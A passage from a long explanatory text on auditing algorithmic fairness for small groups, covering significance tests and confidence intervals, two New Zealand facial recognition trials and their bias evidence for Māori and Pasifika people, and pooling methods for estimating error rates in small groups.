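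Some groups remain too small for the test to detect any disparity. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects half of all people, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten before the test finds a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of all people, the test cannot find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model rejects every member.

A fixed threshold would avoid inconclusive results, but its results would be unstable. Ferrara and colleagues divided US criminal justice records into training and test data in 20 ways. For one small group, a rule that flagged any gap above ten points found unfairness in about half of the divisions, while the size-adaptive test gave the same answer every time. Ferrara adds in his later thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that fixed thresholds also miss real disparities in large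 groups. The size-adaptive test's consistency is an improvement, but for a small group the test may be inconclusive every time.

### From "no significant difference" to "no difference"

A p-value is the chance of measuring a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. Many researchers call a gap "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. For the 15-point gap in the hospital's false negative rates, it is about 0.3. An auditor might then reason as follows:

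1. The p-value is above 0.05, so the gap is not statistically significant.
2. If the model missed returning patients at different rates in the two groups, the audit would have found a significant gap.
3. Therefore the model misses them at the same rate.

The argument is valid and its first premise is true, but its second premise is false. Even if the true rates were 40% and 25%, an audit with ten returning patients in one group and 200 in the other would find a significant gap only about one time in six. The second premise would be reasonable only if the audit had high power to detect any gap large enough to matter.

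Treating "not significant" as "no difference" is most harmful to small groups because their audits have the least power. A 15-point gap between two groups of 200 would be clearly significant, but the same gap between much smaller groups might not be. An auditor who makes this mistake would report a problem for the large group and clear the model for the small one, although the measured gap is the same.

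A single patient can also change whether a difference counts as significant. If the model had missed five of the ten, the p-value would have been about 0.08, and with six it would have been about 0.01. The sixth miss would have made the evidence against the model somewhat stronger, but it would have changed the label from "no significant difference" to "significant difference".

It is better to report the gap with its interval and explain what the ends of the interval would mean for patients. The auditor could write that the model missed 40% of returning patients in the smaller group and 25% in the larger, a gap of 15 percentage points with a 95% interval from −16 to +46. She could add that a gap of 46 points would be a serious failure and that she cannot rule it out. This gives the hospital a reason to collect more data, ideally with equal sample sizes, or to limit its use of the model in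 the meantime.

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Toward Reliable Estimation of Algorithmic Bias for Minority Groups*, give similar advice for models that predict how students will perform. They recommend reporting intervals rather than p-values, using at least two measures of performance, and avoiding a simple verdict that bias is present or absent. They suggest calculating intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test data. For very small groups a Wilson or Bayesian interval is safer, since Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals too often missed the true rate in small tests.

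An auditor can produce evidence that a gap is small, but she must first decide how large a gap she would accept. If she would accept up to five percentage points in either direction, she can conclude that the gap is acceptable when the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5. If the true error rate is 10% in both groups, she needs about 760 people per group for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion, compared with the 435 she needs to tell 5% from 10%.

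### When a significance test is useful

Significance tests are still useful for screening. An auditor with hundreds of groups cannot investigate every gap, and a test can help her choose which ones to examine with new data. She should also list the groups that were too small to test reliably, because the test may have missed a real gap in them.

A test can also support a decision, such as whether to release a model, if the auditor sets the decision rule before seeing the results. If only worse performance for the small group would change the decision, she can use a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in that direction only. Distinguishing 5% from 10% then takes about 343 people per group instead of 435.

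The result then depends on what the evaluator presumes. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist" who presumes that a model is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" who presumes that it is not. Suppose the required accuracy is 80%, and the model is right for 21 of 30 people in a group, or 70%. An interval of 1.64 standard errors on either side of 70% runs from 56% to 84%. The optimist passes the model because the top of the interval is above 80%, and the pessimist fails it because the bottom is below 80%. With 1,000 people and the same 70% accuracy, the interval would be 68% to 72%, and both would fail the model.

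The optimist's rule gives a developer a reason to test fewer people, since a wide interval makes failure less likely. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In their experiments, however, scores under both rules tended to rise as they added data, partly because the models improved. Under the pessimist's rule, a developer whose model works well has a reason to recruit more people from small groups, because a narrower interval makes passing easier.

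## Two facial recognition trials in New Zealand

Face recognition software compares two images and scores how alike the faces are. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports a match. A false match occurs when it matches images of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches.

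The harm from a facial recognition error depends on how an organisation uses the software. An online identity check compares a selfie with one passport photo, so a false non-match rejects a genuine user and a false match lets an impostor use someone else's identity. A supermarket compares every shopper with a watchlist of past offenders, so a false match can lead staff to eject an innocent person. New Zealand had a trial of each kind in 2024. The identity check trial recorded ethnicity but had few participants, while the supermarket trial scanned millions of faces but did not record ethnicity.

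### The Identity Check evaluation

Identity Check is a government service that lets people prove who they are online by taking a selfie. More than 75,000 people had used it successfully by September 2024, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' page *Identity Check Bias Evaluation*. The page summarises a test the department commissioned from BixeLab, an Australian laboratory. BixeLab's *Identity Check Bias Evaluation* (2024) gives the full results.

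The participants were 148 volunteers from the department's staff: 42 Māori, 16 Pasifika (Pacific peoples) and 90 others. They reported 45 ethnicities, which BixeLab merged into those three groups. Māori were overrepresented, since a random sample of 148 New Zealanders would have included about 26.

The sample was still too small by the test's own standard, which specified 245 people to measure matching accuracy at 95% confidence. BixeLab argued that 148 people were enough to compare groups, but comparing groups usually requires more people than measuring a single overall rate. The sample also included no Māori with tā moko (traditional facial tattoo), although the test plan recommended that they make up 10% to 30% of participants.

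The first step for a user is the liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Of 162 attempts, 21 failed, mostly because of blur, poor lighting or the volunteer's pose. BixeLab reports that everyone passed within three attempts. The upper limit for a test with no errors then gives:

| Group | Volunteers | Final failures | 95% upper limit on true failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
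| Pasifika | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Māori | 42 | 0 | 7% |
| Others | 90 | 0 | 3% |

If the check permanently failed one Pasifika user in 20, there would still be a 44% chance that all 16 volunteers passed. The counts of zero failures are also slightly uncertain, because the logs cover 146 people, all of whom supposedly passed, but BixeLab lists only 141 successful attempts and does not explain the difference.

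Staff in the evaluation may have had an easier time than the public. The department's records show a 94% success rate among people who completed the biometric steps of the live service. In the evaluation, all 146 volunteers got through the selfie stage, though one needed help with his device. Some of the 6% who failed may have been impostors, but others may have had old phones or nobody to help them. The department does not break the 6% down by ethnicity.

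BixeLab next compared the selfies with the volunteers' own passport photos. The software made two false non-matches in 220 comparisons, a rate of 0.9%. BixeLab used a chi-squared test, which measures how far errors depart from an even spread across groups, and found no significant association between errors and ethnicity (p = 0.48).

With only two errors, the test had little chance of finding a difference between groups. Māori made up about 28% of the volunteers. If they supplied the same share of the selfies, and both errors had been on Māori selfies, the p-value would have been about 0.08, which is still not significant.

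To measure false matches, BixeLab compared each selfie with the passport photos of 637 other people. These were the other 145 volunteers in the logs and 492 people chosen at random from the passport database. The 220 selfies produced 220 × 637 = 140,140 comparisons, of which 123 were false matches (0.09%). The false match rate differed by ethnicity (p = 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴) and was higher for Māori and Pasifika. BixeLab does not give the number of false matches in each group, so readers cannot calculate the size of the gap.

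### Dependent comparisons

That p-value greatly overstates the evidence. The chi-squared test assumes that the comparisons are independent, but each selfie appears in 637 of them and some volunteers supplied more than one selfie. A blurred selfie that resembles many faces could produce dozens of false matches, and the test would count each one as new evidence about the person's ethnic group. The Pasifika result comes from roughly 15,000 comparisons but only 16 people.

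The design effect is the factor by which this dependence increases the variance of a measured rate:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of comparisons per selfie, and ρ is the correlation between the results of comparisons that share a selfie. Dividing the chi-squared statistic of 199.5 by the design effect gives a rough correction. The table shows how much the correction depends on ρ, and how concentrated the false matches would have to be to produce each value of ρ.

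| ρ | Concentration of the 123 false matches | Design effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clustering by selfie | 1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.01 | As if all came from about 18 selfies | 7.4 | 0.000001 |
| 0.05 | As if all came from about 4 selfies | 33 | 0.05 |

BixeLab does not say how many selfies the false matches came from. The evidence of a difference would remain strong if they came from 18 or more selfies, but would be borderline if they came from four. This correction is still incomplete, because it ignores volunteers with several selfies and the repeated use of each passport photo. An analyst with the original data could calculate a false match rate for each person and compare those rates, or use a bootstrap that resamples people instead of single comparisons.

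### "No evidence of significant bias"

The department's summary nevertheless concluded that there was "no evidence of significant bias", while acknowledging some variation in false matches for Māori and Pasifika. BixeLab's own report is inconsistent. Its executive summary cites the chi-squared test to support its finding of no significant disparities in matching, although that test found a very large disparity for impostors. Elsewhere, the report recommends further investigation of the higher false match rate.

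The department's conclusion is easier to defend if "bias" means only that the service wrongly rejects genuine users from one group more often. A false match could let the person taking the selfie steal someone else's identity, and the evaluation provides little information about the victims' likely ethnicity. The 492 extra passport photos came without ethnicity data, so BixeLab could group comparisons with them only by the ethnicity of the person in the selfie, who plays the impostor.

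Department staff reviewed the images and attributed part of the difference to blur, side angles, shadows and reflections. They may be right, but the service would still not be equally secure if these problems affected Māori and Pasifika users more often in practice. Repeating the comparisons with better selfies from the same volunteers would show how much of the difference image quality caused.

A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but it might reject more genuine users from one ethnic group than from others, even if the current threshold rejects few from any group. BixeLab found that scores for genuine comparisons were distributed differently across the ethnic groups (p = 0.007), and advised caution about changing the system's settings.

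In RNZ's *AI expert concerned 'no Māori with moko' used in DIA facial recognition* (2024), Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in the ethics of AI and data, rejected the evaluation. He objected to the number of participants, the reliance on departmental staff and the absence of anyone with moko. He argued that if a shadow can interfere with recognition, a facial tattoo might too, causing false non-matches. He wanted a trial with people from the community and testing that was more independent of the department, which has an interest in wider use of the service.

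The upper limits above support his objection to the sample size. His concern about moko is a hypothesis, but the evaluation provides no evidence against it. The department replied that the evaluation was "just one step" and that it intended to work further with Māori and do more studies. Its summary mentions no later test.

### The supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, the cooperative behind the New World and Pak'nSave supermarkets, ran its trial in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*, a law firm's summary, describes the process:

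1. A camera scanned each shopper at the entrance, and the software turned the face into a numerical template.
2. The software compared the template with those on the store's watchlist of people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways.
3. If the score passed the threshold, the system alerted staff.
4. Two trained staff members checked the match before anyone decided how to respond.

The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, monitored the trial and published his inquiry in June 2025. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports 225,972,004 scans, 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches, or about one alert for every 130,000 scans. Some people were scanned more than once, so the number of scans cannot be used to calculate an error rate per shopper.

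Webster found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act because its safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. But he could not be completely confident about the software's effect on Māori and Pacific people, because its overseas developers had not trained it on the New Zealand population.

Foodstuffs had said that the Australian developer used data from Polynesian and Indigenous Australian people, among others (Biometric Update's *New Zealand's Foodstuff defends its use of facial recognition*). This may have reduced the risk of bias, but only test results for each group would show whether it did.

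### Misidentified shoppers and unconfirmed alerts

Counts of misidentified shoppers vary with who counted and how. Foodstuffs North Island initially reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* objected that all five were mistaken identities. The Privacy Commissioner's inquiry found that staff approached nine misidentified people and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

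Sagen, a critic of the trial, derived a much higher figure from the same inquiry. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the inquiry's estimate of up to 13 failures in the checking process. That estimate includes approaches made before two staff had verified the match, so it is not a count of misidentified people. Sagen adds 104 cases with incomplete notes and describes all 117 as potential failures. In 31 of the 104, staff approached the person but did not record whether the match was correct.

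Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports that about half of the alerts led to an approach. Nine misidentifications in roughly 870 approaches is a rate of about 1%. If the 31 people with no recorded result were also misidentified, the rate would be nearly 5%. There is no evidence that they all were, but the notes are too poor to rule out a rate well above 1%.

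The inquiry attributed all nine misidentifications to human error, but the software may also have been at fault. Staff may sometimes have approached the wrong shopper after a correct alert, while in other cases the software may have flagged the wrong face and staff failed to notice. Simpson Grierson reports that Foodstuffs raised the alert threshold from 90% to 92.5% after two misidentifications, which suggests that false matches were part of the problem.

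The other 534 alerts, or 31%, were not confirmed as matches. An unconfirmed alert does not mean that a shopper was wrongly accused. Staff may have seen that the faces differed, in which case the human check worked, or they may have been too busy to check or unable to find the person. The published totals do not separate these possibilities.

The 534 unconfirmed alerts are not a count of the software's false matches either. Some of them could have been correct, and some of the confirmed alerts could have been wrong, since "confirmed" means only that staff agreed with the software. Nobody can check this later from the images alone, because the system deleted matched images by midnight if staff took no action. The totals also exclude people on a watchlist whom the software failed to recognise.

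### Why the trial could not measure bias

According to Consumer NZ, Foodstuffs said it collected no ethnicity data for privacy reasons. One of the misidentified shoppers was a Māori woman. Staff ordered her out of a Rotorua supermarket even though she showed identification. Her case shows that serious harm can occur, but one case is not enough to tell whether Māori face a higher risk.

An auditor who knew the ethnicity of all nine would still need to know what share of shoppers were Māori and who was on the watchlists. If 20% of shoppers were Māori and everyone faced the same risk, four or more of the nine would be Māori about 9% of the time. The watchlists matter because a shopper who resembles many people on a list is more likely to trigger a false match.

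The alerts could have provided better evidence. If 300 of the 1,742 had concerned Māori, an auditor would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference between Māori and other people in the share of alerts that staff could not confirm. The auditor would then have needed to find out whether the difference came from the software, the watchlist photos or the staff.

Taiuru told Consumer NZ that he understood why asking shoppers whether they were Māori could cause offence, but thought staff could have noted when a person did not appear to be white. These notes might have revealed a severe disparity, but they would have relied on guesses about ethnicity, which New Zealand's health protocols forbid for good reason. Staff might also guess ethnicity least accurately for the people they misidentify.

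Webster instead expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy and how staff respond, according to a statement by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Staff or software could rate skin tone from an image without asking about ancestry. But skin tone is a poor substitute for ethnicity because many Māori have light skin, and monitoring it would not reveal a problem with moko.

A separate test with paid volunteers would avoid most of the privacy problem. The volunteers could state their own ethnicity, consent to the use of their photos and walk past the store's cameras, while ordinary shoppers would not have to disclose anything. It would test the software under realistic conditions but would not show whether staff treat real shoppers equally.

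### Evidence from larger tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition on far more people than either New Zealand trial did. Its 2019 study of demographic differences covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest false match rates of any group. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten or more, while false non-match rates differed much less.

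The results make it plausible that another Indigenous people would have a higher false match rate, but they are not an estimate of the rate for Māori. The police photographs also differ from selfies and supermarket video, and developers have replaced many of the algorithms since 2019.

NIST also found that software is more likely to confuse two people of the same sex, age and origin. BixeLab paired people for its impostor comparisons regardless of these characteristics, so many of the comparisons were between a man's selfie and a woman's passport. A thief who chose a victim of similar age and appearance would probably succeed more often than the average rate of 0.09%.

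NIST now updates its results as developers submit new algorithms, and reports errors by sex, age and region of birth. Many algorithms still have much higher false match rates for people born in some regions than in others. Buyers can use these tables to reject products with large differences between groups. But region of birth does not distinguish Māori from other people born in New Zealand, or American Indians from other people born in the United States, so even a good result would not show how well Identity Check works for Māori.

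### Retail use in 2026

New Zealand retailers have expanded their use of facial recognition since the Foodstuffs inquiry. Bunnings, a hardware chain, began with two stores in Hamilton and had systems in 32 North Island stores by June 2026 (Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026)). It hired Taiuru to advise on protections against bias. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori leaders question Bunnings' facial recognition rollout* reports that two staff in the store check each match and are trained to treat people with facial moko respectfully. Anyone the system misidentifies can ask for a response that follows tikanga, or Māori customary practice.

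Taiuru said that Bunnings had gone well beyond other stores, but the company had contracted him, so he was not disinterested. The safeguards may reduce the harm from a false match and make it easier to complain, but they do not show how often the software falsely matches Māori. Better accuracy would not answer every objection either. Mark Kopua, an expert in tā moko, told Te Ao Māori News that capturing a person's image without their understanding is theft.

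Woolworths started a trial at two Auckland supermarkets in late 2026. It had earlier tested systems from four suppliers in a support office, partly because of concerns about bias against Māori and Pacific people (News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026)). Woolworths has said publicly that it examined the systems' accuracy, but the News Wire report doesn't give error rates or the number of Māori or Pacific participants. With those figures, an outside auditor could at least calculate how large a difference in accuracy between groups the office test might have missed.

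Retailers could also share the cost of a larger test. Foodstuffs South Island's own trial uses software from the Australian company Vix Vizion (Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*), and Sagen names the same company as Foodstuffs North Island's supplier. If both use the same version, one study with several hundred Māori and Pacific volunteers could measure the software's false match rates for both companies. Each would still need to check its own cameras, thresholds and watchlist photos, because these also affect the errors shoppers experience.

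## Estimating error rates by borrowing information from other groups

BixeLab tested Identity Check on only 16 Pasifika volunteers, and a hospital may have records of even fewer Tokelauan patients. An auditor who cannot get more cases from a small group can still use results from other groups. If a model errs on about 10% of people in most groups, a measured rate of 50% in a group of four is probably a fluke. Statisticians have long used this reasoning when a national survey includes only a few households in each district. Fay and Herriot, for example, used it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from US census data.

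### Partial pooling

Suppose a model makes errors on 25% of the cases from a small group and 10% of cases overall. The auditor could report 25%, which ignores the other groups, or 10%, which ignores this one. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

pooled estimate = *w* × group's measured rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate

The best weight *w* depends on how far each rate is likely to be from the group's true rate. The measured rate is off by chance, with variance σ²/*n*. Here *n* is the number of cases from the group and σ² is the variance of a single case's result, which for an error rate of 10% is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The overall rate is off because the groups really differ. If τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, the variance of that difference is τ². The expected squared error of the pooled estimate is then

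*w*² × σ²/*n* + (1 − *w*)² × τ²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which gives *w* × σ²/*n* = (1 − *w*) × τ², and therefore

*w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²/*n*)

If τ is 5 percentage points, τ² is 0.0025. With 20 cases, σ²/*n* is 0.0045 and the weight is 0.0025/0.0070, or 0.36, so the pooled estimate is 15.4%. With 200 cases, the weight is 0.85 and the estimate is 22.7%.

In this example σ²/τ² is 36, so the weight also equals *n*/(*n* + 36). The auditor would get the same estimates by adding 36 imaginary cases, with the average error rate of 10%, to the group's real cases. The imaginary cases outnumber the real ones in a group of 20 but make little difference to the estimate for a group of 200.

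With 20 cases, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 6.7 points for the measured rate, 5.0 for the overall rate and 4.0 for the pooled estimate. With 200 cases, pooling reduces the typical error only from 2.1 points to 2.0. These figures are averages over many groups, and pooling can still make a particular group's estimate worse.

An auditor seldom knows τ, but she can estimate it from the spread of the measured rates. Some of that spread is noise, so she subtracts the amount expected from chance, much as Lum and colleagues do when they correct measures of disparity. Empirical Bayes, one of the methods Herlihy and colleagues compare, estimates τ this way. If the measured rates vary no more than expected from chance, the method sets τ to zero and gives every group the same estimated rate. Like a non-significant test result, this is not evidence that the model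 treats all groups equally.

Two groups are too few to estimate τ reliably, so the hospital auditor would have to assume a value. The smaller group's false negative rate is 40%, measured on ten patients, and the larger group's is 25%. If she set τ to 5 percentage points, the estimate for the smaller group would shrink to about 27%, and most of the gap would disappear.

### Structured regression

Simple pooling moves every group towards the same average, even if some groups have more in common than others. A model that works badly for older patients and for Hispanic patients probably works badly for older Hispanic patients too. The "structured regression" of Herlihy and colleagues uses these connections:

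1. Calculate the measured rate for each group.
2. Describe each group by a set of features. For the diabetes records, these were its race, age band and sex, a separate marker for each of the 32 combined groups, and seven averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the measured rates from the features, giving more weight to groups with more cases and penalising large coefficients.
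4. Choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to nine-tenths of the data and tests it on the rest.
5. Report the model's prediction for each group as the estimate.

The fitted coefficients are those that minimise

Σ (predicted rate − measured rate)²/variance + λ × Σ |coefficient|

where λ is the penalty. If λ is zero, the marker for each group lets the model reproduce the measured rates exactly. If λ is very large, every group gets the same average. In between, a group's estimate departs from what its race, age and sex predict only if its own data are strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

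To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues trained a readmission model on a quarter of the diabetes records and treated its performance on the other 73,988 admissions as the truth. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000. In groups of 25 or fewer, structured regression came much closer to the truth than the measured rates, and empirical Bayes did almost as well. Most of the uncertainty remained, since the confidence intervals from structured regression were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones.

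They also applied the regression to speech recognition, using recordings of 105 people. Black men had the highest word error rates and white women the lowest, and the regression moved the estimates for both groups towards the middle. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, a 2024 paper, combines regression with empirical Bayes and reports more precise estimates than regression or the measured rates give alone.

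### Model-based metrics

A false negative rate uses only part of the information in a risk score. A returning patient who scored just below the hospital's threshold counts the same as one who scored far below it. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, use the scores themselves:

1. Fit an "evaluation model" that describes how the scores vary with the patient's outcome, group and other characteristics.
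2. Check how well it predicts scores in held-out data. If it does worse than a simple curve fitted to a group's own scores, revise it or go back to the measured rate for that group.
3. Use it to simulate many scores for each group, and calculate error rates from them.
4. Repeat the process on resampled data to get confidence intervals.

Miller and colleagues used a US health survey to simulate a heart disease risk test for five million people, then drew small samples from that population. In all six versions, at least one evaluation model gave better estimates than the raw data, with the largest improvements in small groups. But when the scores depended on combinations of characteristics, such as race and age together, a simple evaluation model did much worse than the raw data on one performance measure. The check in step 2 detected this problem.

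That failure matters for small populations, because a model may work poorly for older Māori women but not for older people, Māori or women in general. The intervals were also slightly too narrow. When Herlihy and colleagues tried the method on the diabetes data, its intervals missed the true rate much more often than they should have. Miller and colleagues themselves write that there is "no substitute for better data".

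### Using cases with unknown outcomes

A hospital may have risk scores for thousands of patients but know the outcomes of only a few hundred. Ji and colleagues use both these "labelled" cases and the remaining "unlabelled" ones. For each group, they first use the labelled cases to fit a calibration curve, which converts a score into the probability of the outcome. They assume that the groups' curves resemble each other, so a group with few labels gets a curve close to the others.

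They then apply the curves to the unlabelled cases and count each case as a fraction. For example, an unflagged patient with a 30% chance of returning to hospital adds 0.3 to the number of missed patients.

In a census dataset with ten labelled records, this reduced the average error in the estimated accuracy gap between white and other people from 16.5 percentage points to 3.9. With 200 labelled records, the average error in the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell from 16.3 points to 4.3. However, the intervals became too narrow as the number of labels increased, probably because the curves had the wrong shape, which extra unlabelled cases cannot correct.

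Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, criticise the method because its combination of bias and precision can make auditors overconfident. Their alternative predicts the missing outcomes with a separate model for each group. They design these models so that the estimated error rates approach the true ones as the amount of labelled data grows, even if the models are misspecified.

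In two audits, one of health records and one of medical images, their method reduced the variance by about half. This is roughly like doubling the number of labelled cases, and it makes a confidence interval about 30% narrower. The method also doesn't assume that a small group resembles the others, because the extra information comes from the group's own unlabelled members. But it needs enough labelled cases in every group to fit a model, and those cases must be a random sample. It could help a hospital that knows the outcomes of 200 of its 2,000 Māori patients, but not one that has only six Tokelauan patients.

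The 2025 paper *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* presents another method, whose estimates for racial groups in US hospital records were 2.6 times more accurate than those from labelled data alone. The method depends on an estimated relationship between scores and outcomes, so it could mislead an auditor if that relationship were different for a small group.

### Borrowing from outside the test set

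Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, studied a model that a US health system used to decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a special hospital. They estimated its error rates for the outcomes patients would have had without a transfer. Their method starts from an identity:

group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed patients)/(group's share of all patients with the outcome)

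If a group makes up 3% of the patients the risk model missed but 2% of all those who died or returned to hospital, its false negative rate is 1.5 times the overall rate. The overall rate is fairly precise because it uses everyone's data. Wastvedt and colleagues estimate the two shares with models of patients' medical characteristics. Since one of these models only predicts which group a patient belongs to, they can also train it on "external" patients who never received a risk score.

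The method relies on the assumption that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk, whatever their group. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, poor housing raised risk and was more common in one group but was missing from the records. In the researchers' simulations, violating this assumption made the estimated error rates only slightly less accurate.

The amount borrowed depends on how well the external data predict group membership in the main data. Wastvedt and colleagues had records of 8,449 external patients, but the method gave those records a weight of only 0.004. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the new formula and from other patients in the main data.

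An auditor could also borrow information from other organisations that use the same model. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) lets each organisation contribute the average error and number of cases for each group, without sharing individual records. The researchers trained an income model on Californian census data and evaluated it in the 49 other states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data from each place, the method typically halved the error in the estimates and improved them in all but two places.

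This could suit a people whose patients are spread across many hospitals. An auditor could estimate the Māori error rate at one hospital partly from the Māori error rates at others. She would have to assume that the model works similarly for Māori in different hospitals, which is easier to defend than assuming it works similarly for Māori and everyone else.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers for each. Pooling towards a common average barely helped. Adding data on how difficult the questions had been for earlier models, and on which types of task belonged together, reduced the typical error from 8.2 percentage points to 5.9. The study grouped tasks rather than people, but the result suggests that an auditor needs some idea of why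 error rates differ, such as gaps in patients' medical histories, before pooling can help much.

### Tests on Indigenous groups

Researchers have rarely tested these methods on Indigenous peoples. The clearest case is the COVID-19 study, where American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up 1.5% of 3,649 people, or about 55. An older method put their false negative rate at 100% and could not produce a confidence interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%. There were only 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, so Wastvedt and colleagues merged them with Asian patients. They acknowledge that groups can still be too small for their method, although it gave a useful estimate for Black patients even though the model had missed only 11 of them.

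Khodak and colleagues used census data with nine racial categories, including Indigenous ones, but they averaged their results across groups and left groups with fewer than 40 records out of the accuracy calculations. Herlihy and colleagues used diabetes records that had no Indigenous category, only "other". None of these tests produced an estimate for Māori.

### How pooling can hide a disparity

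The main objection to pooling is that it assumes the small group resembles the others. If the assumption is wrong, pooling shrinks a real disparity, and shrinks it most where there is least data. With simple partial pooling, the average result is

average pooled gap = *w* × true gap

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 25% for each of two groups and 10% overall. The auditor has 20 cases from one group and 200 from the other. On average, she would report 15.4% for the smaller group and 22.7% for the larger, although the model is equally bad for both. A developer who started with the highest reported rate would fix the larger group's problem first.

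The formula treats the group's true rate as a random draw from the same distribution as the other groups' rates. With τ at 5 points, a rate of 25% is three standard deviations above the average, so the formula treats most of the evidence for it as noise. But a group may have a problem that no other group shares. For example, face recognition software might fail on tā moko, and other groups' results would not reveal this. With 20 cases and a true rate of 25%, the pooled estimate would reach 20% in only about one in ten audits.

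The developers of these methods recognise the problem. Khodak and colleagues write that their estimates are "biased towards *less disparity*" and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions. Kawano and colleagues note that the assumptions matter most for the small groups whose estimates rely most on data from other groups.

Pooling makes false alarms from noisy measured rates less extreme. With 20 cases, the pooled estimate has a smaller typical error than the measured rate when the group's true rate is between about 4% and 24%. The measured rate is better for groups with true rates above 24%, which are the groups an audit most needs to find. Pooling therefore improves a table of estimates as a whole, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular small group has a serious problem.

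### Reporting pooled estimates

An auditor can reduce the risk by reporting the measured and pooled rates together. If a model makes five errors in 20 cases, the measured rate is 25%, and its Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%, entirely above the overall rate of 10%. The pooled interval runs from 7.5% to 23.2%, which includes the overall rate but excludes the measured rate. A reader who saw only the pooled result might conclude that there was no clear evidence of a disparity, even though the measured result alone would suggest that there was.

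She should also show what happens when she changes τ:

| Assumed τ | Pooled estimate, 20 cases | Pooled estimate, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| 5 points | 15.4% | 22.7% |
| 10 points | 20.3% | 24.4% |

With 20 cases, the estimate could be close to the average or double it, depending on the assumed value of τ, which the data can barely test. If the hospital would act on a rate of 20% but not 11%, the auditor should explain that the hospital's decision depends on τ.

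The choice of comparison groups can matter just as much. Suppose the 20 patients are Tokelauan, and the error rate is 10% for all patients but 20% for Pacific patients. With the same weight, pooling towards the Pacific average gives an estimate of 21.8% instead of 15.4%. Tokelauan patients and health workers may know which communities use the same clinics or need the same interpreters, so the auditor should choose the comparison groups with them. They should decide before anyone sees the results, so that no one can pick the groups that give the answer they want.

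The auditor can check a pooling method against held-out data. Kawano and colleagues split their sample into five parts, fit each method to four of them and compare its estimates with the measured rates in the fifth. They also correct for noise in the held-out rates. Without this correction, the check overstated the chosen method's error about fourfold. In one test, they weighted each category by its share of the total. An auditor who did this with ethnic groups could approve a method that works for large groups but fails for Tokelauans, so she should check the results for small groups separately.

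### Synthetic data, repeated audits and oversampling

Synthetic test data are computer-generated cases made to resemble real ones. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, train a generative model on real data and use it to produce extra test cases for small groups. They report that this gives more accurate estimates for minority groups than the real test data alone, and intervals that contain the true value more often.

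However, the artificial cases contain no new observations of the group. If a dataset has five Tokelauan patients, a thousand synthetic ones can reflect only those five and whatever the generator has learned from other people. Generating them is therefore another form of pooling, and the same objection applies. An auditor who treated the thousand cases as real would also get a confidence interval about 14 times too narrow. The interval has to allow for errors in the generator, as van Breugel and colleagues try to do.

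Repeated audits add real observations. A hospital that sees 20 suitable patients from a group every three months would have 200 after two and a half years. The auditor can combine them if the model and the way staff use it stay the same, but if a software update changes the model partway through, the combined data would mix the error rates of two different models. The hospital may also be harming patients while it waits for the data.

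Oversampling means deliberately including more people from a small group than a random sample of the population would contain. It gives results sooner and does not require the group to resemble any other, and some Māori researchers regard it as an entitlement. In the example with τ at 5 points, the group's own data get half the weight in the pooled estimate at 36 cases and 90% at 324 cases. In an island community of 1,500, 324 people are more than a fifth of the population.

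The auditor should still choose people at random within the group. Kawano and colleagues simulated an evaluation in which graders were about twice as likely to see chatbot responses that users had rejected. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A hospital that checked outcomes only for Māori patients who had complained would have the same problem, however many complaints it received.

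## Equal explanatory power: how large a sample a minority is owed

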